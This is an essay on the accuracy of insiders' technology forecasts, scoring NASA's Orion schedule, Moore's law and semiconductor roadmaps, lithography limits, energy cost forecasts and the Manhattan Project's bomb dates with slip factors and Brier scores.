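# How well insiders with private data have forecast new technologies

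## What an insider forecast is and how to score one

An insider forecast is a prediction about a technology by someone who works on it and can see data that the public cannot. Chip engineers, fusion physicists, drug developers and spacecraft managers make such forecasts, and governments and investors act on them. These forecasts have a mixed reputation because insiders know more than outsiders but also want the project to succeed, usually need money for it, and may have joined because they had unusual faith in it. One can check whether the knowledge outweighs the hope if somebody wrote the forecast down and the date it was for has passed.

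Private information means the developer's unpublished test results, designs, costs or schedules. An outsider instead has a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before. The set of similar past projects that supplies the base rate is the reference class. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew the same distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department, using the example of a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel. The author, style and plot are one kind of evidence, and the usual sales of novels are another. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely far too heavily on the first kind, and that knowing a case in detail or being intensely involved in it makes this worse because the case comes to look unique. The access that gives insiders private information therefore also tends to make them overlook the base rate.

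### Forecast, target and promise

In September 2015 NASA finished a major review of Orion, the capsule it was building to take astronauts around the Moon, and committed to being ready for a first crewed launch no later than April 2023. The engineers kept working toward August 2021, according to Spaceflight Now's *Orion spacecraft may not fly with astronauts until 2023*. Robert Lightfoot, NASA's associate administrator, put 70 percent confidence on the later date but gave no figure for the earlier one. *NASA pushes first flight of Orion spacecraft with crew to 2023* (2015) quotes him as having "not a very high confidence level" in the 2021 date because of the sort of trouble that had come up in past programmes, which is a base-rate argument made by an insider.

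August 2021 was a target, which is what an organisation aims for, and April 2023 was a promise, which is what it tells others it will do. The forecast, or what somebody actually expected, was the 70 percent. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, makes a similar distinction and says businesses often confuse the three. August 2021 should not be scored as a failed prediction, because the man in charge did not predict it. In The Planetary Society's *Orion Enters Fabrication Phase, but Possible Launch Slip Looms* (2015), he says he asked the team to keep planning toward that date.

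Keeping an ambitious target has drawbacks, though. The next year, *Orion Multi-Purpose Crew Vehicle* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, described managers who spent most of the available budget on current work, held their cost reserves for the end of the early schedule, and put off technical problems to stay within budget. Aiming for 2021 may well have made the programme less likely to meet its 2023 date.

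The 70 percent came from a simulation. *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince 2019), a presentation by a cost manager at one of NASA's centres, describes the method. Analysts list every remaining task with its cost and a range of possible durations, add the known risks with a probability for each, and run the whole schedule many times with random draws. NASA then commits to a date and budget that 70 percent of the runs meet. The result depends on the quality of the inputs, and GAO found that Orion's schedule estimate met or substantially met only one of eight best practices. NASA replied that its analysis was rigorous enough to support the commitment.

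The mission, by then renamed Artemis II, lifted off on 1 April 2026 (Cutmore 2026, *Artemis II in pictures*; Drake 2026, *NASA's Artemis II mission launched four astronauts to the moon*).

### The slip factor

The simplest score for a date is the slip factor, the time a project actually took from the date of the forecast divided by the time forecast. A project that finishes exactly on time has a slip factor of 1, and an early one scores below 1. In September 2015, the promised date of April 2023 was 91 months away. The launch came after about 126 months, so the slip factor for the promise is roughly 1.4. For the August 2021 target, which was 71 months away, it is 1.8.

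A slip factor is more useful than a count of months late for comparing, say, a space capsule with a drug trial. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that development projects in different technologies look impossible to compare in absolute terms but can be compared by percentage overrun, which depends on how realistic the planning was.

We can also estimate what an outsider would have forecast for Orion. Prince compared planned and actual schedules for NASA missions, measured from about the stage Orion had reached in 2015. The missions overran by 28 percent on average and 21 percent at the median, with a range from zero to 116 percent. Adding 28 percent to the 71 months in the team's own schedule moves its date from August 2021 to April 2023, the month NASA promised. Prince's missions were mostly robotic and smaller, and some flew after 2015, so no outsider could have done exactly this calculation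 at the time. NASA's date roughly matched the base rate, but Orion still missed it by three years.

Insiders' forecasts sometimes get worse as the date gets closer. In August 2021 the Orion programme set a new baseline of May 2024 for the flight, 33 months ahead. The flight happened after 56 months, a slip factor of 1.7, even though the programme had six more years of test data than when it set the previous baseline.

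A slip factor combines all the reasons for a delay. The 2021 baseline also added docking equipment to the requirements, and the 2015 commitment covered only the capsule, while a launch needed a rocket and ground systems too. Some of the slip factor of 1.4 therefore comes from a change of plan.

### The Brier score and calibration

When an insider states a probability, one can score that too. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a rule that would stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing forecasts they didn't believe in order to score better. For each possible outcome, his rule squares the difference between the stated probability and 1 if the outcome happened, or 0 if it did not. It adds up the squares for each forecast, then averages these totals over all the forecasts. Perfect forecasting scores 0, and complete certainty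 in the wrong outcome scores 2.

For Orion the two outcomes were "ready by April 2023", at 0.7, and "not ready", at 0.3. The second happened. The score is 0.7² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, where somebody who had called it a coin toss would have scored 0.5. (For yes-or-no questions many people now keep only one of the two equal terms, which halves every score.)

The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is 2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]. This is smallest when p equals q, so announcing a higher or lower number worsens the expected score. Targets and promises carry no such incentive for honesty.

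One bad score proves little, because a person who says 70 percent should be wrong three times in ten, and Orion could have been one of the three. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be judged only over many forecasts. It also differs from skill. In Brier's worked example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Saying "30 percent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. The forecaster scored a better 0.19 by telling the wet occasions from the dry ones.

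Technology insiders seldom get the practice that calibration seems to need. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and quick feedback. A manager who launches one new capsule in a decade gets neither repetition nor quick feedback.

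### Which forecasts survive to be scored

Orion is an unusually clean case because NASA has to report its commitments to Congress and the White House budget office. Private firms don't have to report most of their schedules, so the surviving record is mostly what people chose to say in public, at a product launch or in an interview. The people who choose to speak are not a representative sample of insiders.

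*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research project AI Impacts, describes several ways this distorts the record of predictions about human-level AI. People tend to state views that they think others don't share. Someone who expects a great change in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People who compile predictions also miss negative ones. For example, Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and a well-known dataset counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

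AI Impacts very roughly estimates that public statements give median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. That gap measures only the difference between people who volunteer a view and people who answer when asked. Both groups are also biased because optimists about a field are more likely to enter it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates this second bias at roughly decades, based mostly on a large disagreement between researchers who work specifically on general AI and other AI researchers. This estimate is less reliable than the first, since the two groups of researchers may also differ in what they know.

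Systematic surveys of insiders are rare. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic and a sample of US adults. Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Surveying staff broadly avoids relying on the most outspoken insiders. But until 2030, nothing can show whether the staff's answers reflect private information or the optimism of people who chose to work there.

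The choice of cases can also distort the score. Suppose that insiders make 100 forecasts and 40 come in late, and that writers remember half of the late ones but only one in ten of the rest. Writers will then remember 26 forecasts, 20 of them late, and a reader who tallies those will conclude that insiders miss 77 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent. A collection of famous successes misleads in the opposite direction. Insiders are prone to this second error themselves. Kahneman and Tversky warned that an expert judging how predictable things are may mostly recall surprises, or the memorable occasions when a strong first impression turned out right.

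Even careful datasets lose cases in this way. Prince started with 65 missions and dropped 15 for missing or problematic data, including the James Webb Space Telescope, which launched in December 2021 after one of NASA's most notorious delays. Another dozen lacked the early estimates needed to calculate growth. A cancelled programme, such as the Constellation effort that preceded Orion, has no slip factor.

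Forecasts that come true get little attention. One example is from February 2026, when Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. It gave a date of 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, by the company's own assessment. The work took 229 days against a forecast of 316, a slip factor of 0.72.

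### When private information helps

The small model below illustrates how biased an insider can be and still be worth listening to. Its numbers were chosen to be easy to follow, not estimated from data.

Let T be the natural logarithm of the true remaining time. On a log scale, being off by a factor of two is the same size of error whether the project takes two years or twenty. The outsider knows only the base rate, a normal distribution for T with mean μ and variance σ₀², so the outsider's best forecast is μ, with a mean squared error of σ₀².

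The insider sees a signal S equal to T + b + noise. The noise averages zero and has variance σₛ². The bias b is negative for an optimist. An insider who simply announces S has a mean squared error of b² + σₛ², and so beats the outsider only if

b² + σₛ² < σ₀².

A more careful insider blends, forecasting wS + (1 − w)μ with w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₛ²), which would be the ideal weight if there were no bias. The error is then w(b + noise) + (1 − w)(μ − T). Noise and T are independent, so the mean squared error is w²b² + w²σₛ² + (1 − w)²σ₀², and with this w the last two terms add up to (1 − w)σ₀². The blend beats the outsider when w²b² is less than wσ₀², which comes to

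b² < σ₀² + σₛ².

Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same kind of shrinking. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000, and believes he could rank pairs of manuscripts correctly 80 percent of the time. They convert that 80 percent into a correlation of about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. Their factor is the correlation, and w is its square. They differ because the publisher's hunch already has the same spread as real sales, but noise makes a raw signal more spread out than the truth.

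For example, suppose σ₀ is 0.7, so about two thirds of similar projects take between half and twice the typical time. Suppose also that σₛ is 0.3, so the insider's noise is about a third either way. If the insider expects half the true time, b is the logarithm of one half, or −0.69.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, base rate only | 0.49 | 2.0 |
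| Insider, signal only | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| Insider, blended with w = 0.84 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| Listener who doubles the insider's time, then blends | 0.08 | 1.3 |

The insider has far better information than the outsider, but using it alone still scores worse than the base rate. Blending the two scores only slightly better than the base rate, because the weight w corrects for noise but not for bias. At these settings, the raw signal beats the base rate as long as the insider expects more than 53 percent of the true time, and the blend does so down to 47 percent.

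The last row is the one that matters to a listener, because somebody who knows that this sort of insider has a typical slip factor of 2 can correct the bias and keep the information. Real insiders differ in how biased they are. If b varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.4, doubling overcorrects some and undercorrects others, and the error (with w recalculated for the extra noise) rises from 0.08 to 0.17, which is still about a third of the outsider's.

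The comparison favors the outsider by assuming that the base rate is right. For something really new, the reference class may be a guess. Kahneman and Tversky's example of an essentially unique problem was the date of an effective cure for leukemia. An outsider whose μ is off by d has an error of σ₀² + d². If d is 0.3, which makes the outsider's typical time about a third too long, the error is 0.58. The insider who expects half the true time and uses only the biased signal has a smaller error.

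## Semiconductor roadmaps and forecasts from a measured trend

An insider's data are most useful when they are past measurements of the quantity being forecast. A chip engineer can forecast how many components will fit on a chip in ten years by plotting how many fit today and in earlier years, then extending the line. People in the chip industry have published such forecasts since 1965, and enough of the target dates have passed to score them.

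### Moore's line

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first companies to make integrated circuits, which put many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his forecast began as an internal company paper in which he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964.

In the published version of *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components to a simple circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain size so many circuits are defective that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the size with the lowest cost per component at 50 components in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970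 and 65,000 in 1975. His plot starts with a single transistor in 1959, and doubling every year from there gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, by 1975.

Moore also checked that 65,000 transistors would fit on a silicon wafer. Manufacturers could already fit a transistor into a square two thousandths of an inch wide, so 65,000 would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were an inch or more across. He saw no law of nature that would prevent manufacturers from reducing defects, and thought that engineering effort would be enough.

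Thirty years later, Moore (1995) checked his own forecast in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. The most complex chip on sale in 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory, which had 32,000 components by his count. His forecast was too high by a factor of two, after a decade in which the count had grown about 640-fold. At the pace he forecast, a factor of two is one year's progress. He added that he had not expected much precision and had mainly wanted to persuade people that integrated circuits had a future. The forecast was good despite this commercial motive.

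### How unreleased products spoiled the 1975 forecast

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel and had more data. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he separated the trend into its causes. Annual doubling since 1959 meant growth of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface. That source was running out, because in the newest memories, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), the components already sat side by side. Moore allowed for one more factor of four from design and forecast that doubling would slow to once every two years.

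Moore's reasoning was right, but he got the date of the slowdown wrong. He predicted that annual doubling would continue until about 1980 because he knew that Intel had a 64,000-bit CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on one four times larger. Then engineers traced random memory errors to alpha particles from the chips' packaging. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and Intel never sold the new memories. The slowdown started at once. In 1995 Moore blamed his error on "too much visibility into what I believed to be the near future".

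A line that keeps doubling every year until 1980 ends up about 5.7 times higher than one that slows to doubling every two years in 1975. Moore would have forecast better from the measured part of the trend. Growth of 640-fold in 16 years is a doubling every 21 months, and he found that the industry stayed very close to that rate for the next twenty years. His counts of past chips measured the quantity he was forecasting, while the unreleased chips were still plans, and he gave no weight to the chance that Intel would drop them.

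### The shared roadmap

From 1992 the industry made its forecasts together. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, is an insider account of the process by staff of SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, with Moore chairing its technology committee, brought about 200 people from companies, universities and government to a three-day workshop in Texas. Eleven working groups each took one subject, such as lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. They circulated a draft beforehand, argued until they reached consensus and then held an open debate. This produced a set of tables running 15 years ahead, to 2007.

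This became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), which had further editions in 1994 and 1997. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The last edition came out in 2016.

The 1994 group started by assuming that complexity would keep growing fourfold every three years. Many experts doubted this, but according to Spencer and Seidel, the participants could not agree on when or how progress would slow, so the organisers kept the assumption.

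The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) had 839 volunteer participants, more than half of them from chipmakers. A central committee set the main numbers from the top down, partly to balance the working groups' tendency to become conservative. The specialists saw every unsolved problem in their own field, and the committee held them to the historical rate. The editors coloured a cell red where nobody knew how to manufacture something, and they warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat a red number as sure to happen. They presented each number as both a target and a best current estimate, whereas Orion's managers had separate dates for the two.

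A forecast of this sort can help make itself come true. To print finer lines, a chipmaker needs a new light source, lens, light-sensitive coating, mask and inspection tool. These often come from different suppliers, each of which needs years to develop its product and doesn't want to be ready three years before the rest. A common date lets them all invest for the same year, and Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations used the roadmap to set their own plans. The IEEE, an engineering society, called Moore's law "a self-fulfilling prophecy" when it reprinted Moore's 1965 article in 2006.

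It is hard to say how much of the trend the roadmap caused. Moore's 1995 plot shows line widths shrinking along the same exponential for 35 years, and the roadmap had existed for only the last three. Before that, chip companies may have treated Moore's own trend line as a target. The ITRS editors argued more narrowly that a shared plan was necessary to keep the trend going because research had become too expensive for any one company. That seems plausible, but it also means foresight doesn't deserve all the credit for the roadmap's accuracy, since the forecasters and their colleagues were spending billions to make the forecasts come true.

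### Scoring the roadmaps

The 1994 edition forecast lines of 0.13 microns (130 nanometres, or nm) for 2004, and the 1999 edition forecast them for 2002. Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry reached that width in 2001, so both slip factors are about 0.7. They aren't precise to two decimal places, because the definitions of line width changed a little between editions. Still, in any field, an industry rarely beats its ten-year forecast by three years.

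The number of components held up over a much longer period. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the last ITRS edition, mentions chips with 15 billion transistors in 2016. Counting from Moore's 32,000 components in 1975, that is 18.8 doublings in 41 years, or one every 2.2 years, where Moore had said two. (The 1975 chip was a memory and the 2016 chip was not, so this is a rough comparison.)

The roadmap's near-term forecasts of clock speed, the number of steps a processor runs per second, were about right, but its long-term forecasts were far too high. The 1999 edition forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001, and Design & Reuse (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching it. The 2001 edition forecast 11.5 GHz for 2010, 19.3 GHz for 2013 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, in a long-term table that Kahng (2002) reproduced in a talk. Speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and most desktop processors in 2016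 ran at 3 to 4 GHz, so the forecast for that year was too high by a factor of seven or more.

Both quantities had long, smooth, measured histories, so nobody could have predicted from the smoothness which trend would break. The difference was in the physics. The power a chip draws rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades each shrink let engineers lower the voltage, so faster chips did not overheat. In 1995 Moore described this as an exception to Murphy's law, in which "everything gets better simultaneously". But transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so the voltage stopped falling. The 2001 edition, which forecast 28.8 GHz, put leakage first in its own list of near-term grand challenges. The working group that set clock speeds might have seen the problem if it had split past gains by source and asked which source was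 about to run out, as Moore did for chip complexity in 1975.

The roadmap's forecasts of wafer size also failed. Larger wafers yield more chips per pass through the factory. The 1992 edition forecast wafers of up to 400 mm by 2007. The 1994 edition settled on 300 mm, and in 2001 the editors expected 450 mm to come next, though they doubted that anyone could grow such large crystals at a reasonable cost. Chipmakers never adopted 450 mm wafers. A shared date was not enough, probably because the equipment makers would have had to pay to redesign their machines and would then have sold fewer of them.

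### Optical lithography and pessimistic insiders

The insiders' errors described so far were mostly optimistic, but lithography experts were too pessimistic for decades. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson 1994, published in *Research Policy* in 1995) draws on costs and sales for every commercial development project on lithography machines from 1962 to 1986, and on interviews with over a hundred people in the industry. Experts had been confidently predicting since 1977 that lithography with light was about to reach its limit.

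The prediction rested on a standard formula from optics. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

k₁ × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ covers things such as the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating. The depth over which the image stays sharp is k₂ × wavelength / NA², with k₂ about 0.5. A bigger lens therefore prints finer lines but shrinks the depth of focus faster. Chipmakers around 1980 wanted a depth of focus three times the feature size. Setting k₂/NA² equal to 3k₁/NA, with k₁ = 1, gives a maximum NA of 0.167. The experts thought that 240 nm was about the shortest practical wavelength, and 240 divided by 0.167 is about 1,440 nm, or 1.44 microns. Everything after that, they concluded, would need X-rays or beams of electrons.

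The formula was correct, but the numbers that went into it were out of date within a few years.

| Assumptions, all at 240 nm | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts around 1978 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger lenses, depth of focus equal to feature size | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| The same, with the best laboratory coatings and process control | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

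Henderson traces each mistake to something the experts took for granted. The machines of the late 1970s focused light with mirrors, which were hard to push past an aperture of 0.167. Newer machines used glass lenses, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which entered the market in the early 1980s, made those lenses much larger. The rule about depth of focus reflected how well chipmakers could control their factories at the time, and that control later improved. The experts had excellent data on their machines' performance but mistook current performance for a limit. Moore had similar data but extrapolated its rate of change. Extending the trend in past feature sizes would have given a better forecast than the physics argument did.

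Experts repeatedly underestimated how small optical lithography could print. In 1994 they put the limit at about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years. In 1995 Moore doubted that conventional optics could get below 0.18 microns. He remembered that some people had said the same about one micron, but thought the materials posed a real obstacle this time. Six years later the industry was at 0.13 microns, and Shelden (2002) reported in *Review of the 2001 ITRS update* that it expected to use light down to 0.065 microns.

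Pessimism about optical lithography went together with optimism about its successors. Around 1987, SEMATECH's planners listed X-rays as an option for 0.35 microns, and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But optical lithography kept improving, and a successor had to beat what it could do by the time the successor was ready. Henderson notes that the first X-ray machines aimed at 1 to 1.5 microns, and that by the early 1990s they would have needed to reach 0.1 microns to be worth buying. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, faced the same problem, along with severe engineering problems of its own. Chipmakers began using it in volume in 2019, more than a decade later than its developers had planned.

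Forecasts could come out right even when the reasoning behind them was wrong. In 2001 the industry was preparing for 157 nm light, although the ITRS's *Lithography* (2001) noted that nobody had found an affordable protective cover for the masks. Chipmakers later gave up on 157 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer instead, which let them keep using the older 193 nm light.

Such pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives, which found that when a company believed a technology was near its limit, it moved money elsewhere, and its own progress on that technology then stalled. Optical lithography kept improving because enough other companies continued to fund it.

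### One company and a whole industry

The ITRS counted a technology as in production once two companies were making 10,000 parts a month with it. This is a much easier thing to forecast than the schedule of one particular company. Suppose five companies each have an even chance of being ready on time, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of them make it is 26/32, or 81 percent. (Real chipmakers share suppliers, so their delays are not independent and the true advantage is smaller.)

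Intel's 10 nm process is the best-known example of a single company falling behind. In July 2015, after Intel had already postponed the process, its chief executive told investors to expect the first product in the second half of 2017. Volume shipments came in 2019, a slip factor of roughly 1.8. Intel had led the industry for years, and its engineers could see defect rates that outsiders could not. The company was trying to pack transistors about 2.7 times more densely in one step, without extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC started volume production at a similar density in 2018, so the industry's trend continued without Intel.

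### Trend lines against expert judgement

Moore's method needs no inside access if the past data are public, so researchers can test it on other technologies and compare its results with experts' forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by extending the average of only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

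They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If one estimates μ from m past changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from shocks accumulating, and the second from error in estimating the trend. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, because good and bad years tended to cluster. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for the clustering, the formula matched the data well at nearly every horizon.

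For transistors, μ is −0.50 a year and K is 0.24. The ten-year forecast is that cost will fall by a factor of about 150, and with m = 5 the corrected formula gives a typical error of a factor of 5.5 either way. That range is wide, but transistors get far cheaper anywhere within it. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend.

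There are two reasons to discount these results a little. First, Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using the whole history, including the years being forecast. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to leave out nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. (Expert forecasts of that cost were also too low, by about a factor of three for decades.) Second, a trend needs a stable unit, such as a kilowatt-hour. Television sets and AI benchmark scores are not stable units. The choice of trend seems to matter less. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, forecast best. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly better than extending the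 trend over time.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and Diaz Anadon, 2021) makes the most direct comparison between experts and trend models. It covers six energy technologies and compares four trend models with expert elicitations, in which specialists give a range of likely values, usually with probabilities attached. The models were fitted only to data from before each forecast date, and both methods were scored against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the research centres involved. Both methods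 overestimated costs for five of the six technologies.

The models forecast more accurately than these experts, even though only the experts could use unpublished information. Six technologies is a small sample, all six are in energy, and government policies helped to push several of the costs down together, so Meng and colleagues don't claim that models beat experts in general. Still, the experts erred in the same direction as the lithographers, and they were overconfident, giving narrower ranges than the models. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports a 2020 survey in which wind power specialists put 2050 costs at half of what experts had predicted five years earlier.

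Trend models are less useful when a technology is too new to have a history, and the choice of model can then matter a good deal. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for machines that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible models gave materially different cost projections from the same learning rate.

One way around this is to ask experts a question they can answer better. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked specialists how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than what it will cost. The researchers then looked up how fast costs had fallen for past technologies with similar ratings and used that as a base rate for the new one. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to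 100 percent of the actual costs.

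## Wartime scientists and the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Unlike Moore, whose industry had been making circuits for years, the scientists who forecast the first atomic bomb had no past trend to extend, but they understood most of the physics. By 1941 they knew that a neutron can split an atom of uranium-235, that the split releases more neutrons, and that in a large enough lump (a critical mass) the splitting multiplies until the lump blows itself apart. They did not know how to produce kilograms of uranium-235, which makes up only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest.

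### Dates for the first bomb

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941), which advised the British government, concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The chemical company ICI estimated that a plant could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The committee added that this estimate assumed no "major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character". It allowed one or two months to work out the gun that would fire two pieces of uranium together, and expected this work to cause no delay. Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs, worked on guns for about two years.

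Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for President Roosevelt, and his deputy James Conant forecast in June 1942 that a bomb would be ready by early 1944, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. A year later Bush told Roosevelt that the date had moved to January 1945. On 30 December 1944 General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, gave Roosevelt a report with a new date of early August 1945.

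The table scores these forecasts against 1 August 1945, about when the first combat bomb was ready. The crew waited for better weather and dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Months forecast | Months taken | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941, MAUD Committee | End of 1943 | 30 | 49 | 1.6 |
| June 1942, Bush and Conant | Early 1944 | 20 | 38 | 1.9 |
| December 1942, Bush's committee | Around New Year 1945 | 25 | 32 | 1.3 |
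| June 1943, Bush | January 1945 | 18 | 25 | 1.4 |
| December 1944, Groves | Early August 1945 | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |

The MAUD figure is a little unfair, because the committee assumed that construction would start soon and warned that any delay would push the date back by the same amount. The Americans committed to full production only in mid-1942. Counting MAUD's 30 months from then gives the end of 1944, which is much closer to the actual date than the forecast by Bush and Conant, who had another year of research to draw on.

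Part of the reason may be that the research had been encouraging. Bush (1942), in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, wrote in March that the explosive looked more powerful than he had thought, that a bomb would need less of it, and that production looked more certain. In June he and Conant put the amount needed at 5 to 10 kilograms. By December the estimate was 15 to 25 kilograms, which meant larger plants, and the forecast date had slipped by most of a year. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

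The December forecast came from a committee that Bush chaired, and the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) has its text. Two weeks earlier a team in Chicago had run the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and a panel of industrial engineers had just reviewed the project as a manufacturing problem. The committee gave three dates for making a bomb a month, with a chance for each:

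- before June 1944, "an extremely small one"
- before January 1945, "somewhat better"
- before or during the first half of 1945, "good"

Production missed the third date by about a month. But the committee's summary, which a busy reader would see first, gave the turn of the year as the "best estimates", although the body of the report gave that date a chance only somewhat better than extremely small. The slip factor is 1.3 measured against the summary's date and about 1.0 measured against the date the committee called good.

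In the same report, the physicists put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at all at 95 percent or better, but the committee expressed its confidence in the schedule only in words.

The committee's cost estimate was much worse. It expected the whole programme to cost around $400 million, but the government had spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945. The army built three kinds of uranium separation plant, as well as reactors to make plutonium, a second explosive. Ample money and the use of several methods at once, which also helped Apollo, prevented delays that errors would otherwise have caused. Even so, the seven months mattered because Germany, the original target, surrendered in May 1945.

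Groves's forecast of December 1944 was accurate because most of the remaining work was production. The separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were running, so he could see how fast enriched uranium was accumulating. In April 1945 he repeated the date in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* and did not expect a second gun bomb until towards the end of the year. The long gap between the two bombs suggests that the uranium supply set the date. By then he was extrapolating from a measured rate, much as Moore did.

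### The plutonium gun

The uranium bomb, which used a gun to fire pieces of uranium together, was the more conservative of the project's two bombs. Los Alamos had expected to use a gun for plutonium too, and *Trinity Test*, a history of the 1945 test, describes the plutonium gun as the laboratory's main focus until August 1944. *Manhattan*, the army's official history, explains that the staff strongly favored guns because gun makers already understood the mechanics, so a properly designed weapon seemed almost certain to work.

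Plutonium was the weak point. When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, nobody had enough of it to test. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, it was still possible, though extremely unlikely, that some unmeasured property would rule out a plutonium explosion. The first samples came from cyclotrons, which made only tiny quantities, and their properties were suitable for a gun-type bomb.

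In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured plutonium from a reactor, where some of the atoms absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240. This isotope splits on its own and constantly gives off neutrons. A gun-type bomb takes roughly a thousandth of a second to bring its pieces of plutonium together. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction during that time, the bomb blows itself apart before the pieces have fully met, and most of the material is wasted.

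The chance that no stray neutron starts a reaction while the pieces of a gun-type bomb come together is about e⁻ⁿ, where n is the average number of neutrons that would start one in that time. With plutonium from the planned big reactors, n would have been in the tens, so a gun had effectively no chance of working. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944.

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This takes a few millionths of a second, so n falls below one, but nobody had used explosives so precisely before. The laboratory had been studying implosion as a second option and now moved most of its people onto it.

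In early 1944, almost everyone inside the project expected the plutonium gun to work, and a very well informed outsider would have expected the same. A single measurement of reactor-made plutonium then changed the forecast more than any argument could have. This private information was especially valuable, and nobody outside the project could have had it, because the measurement was possible only after the project had built a reactor.

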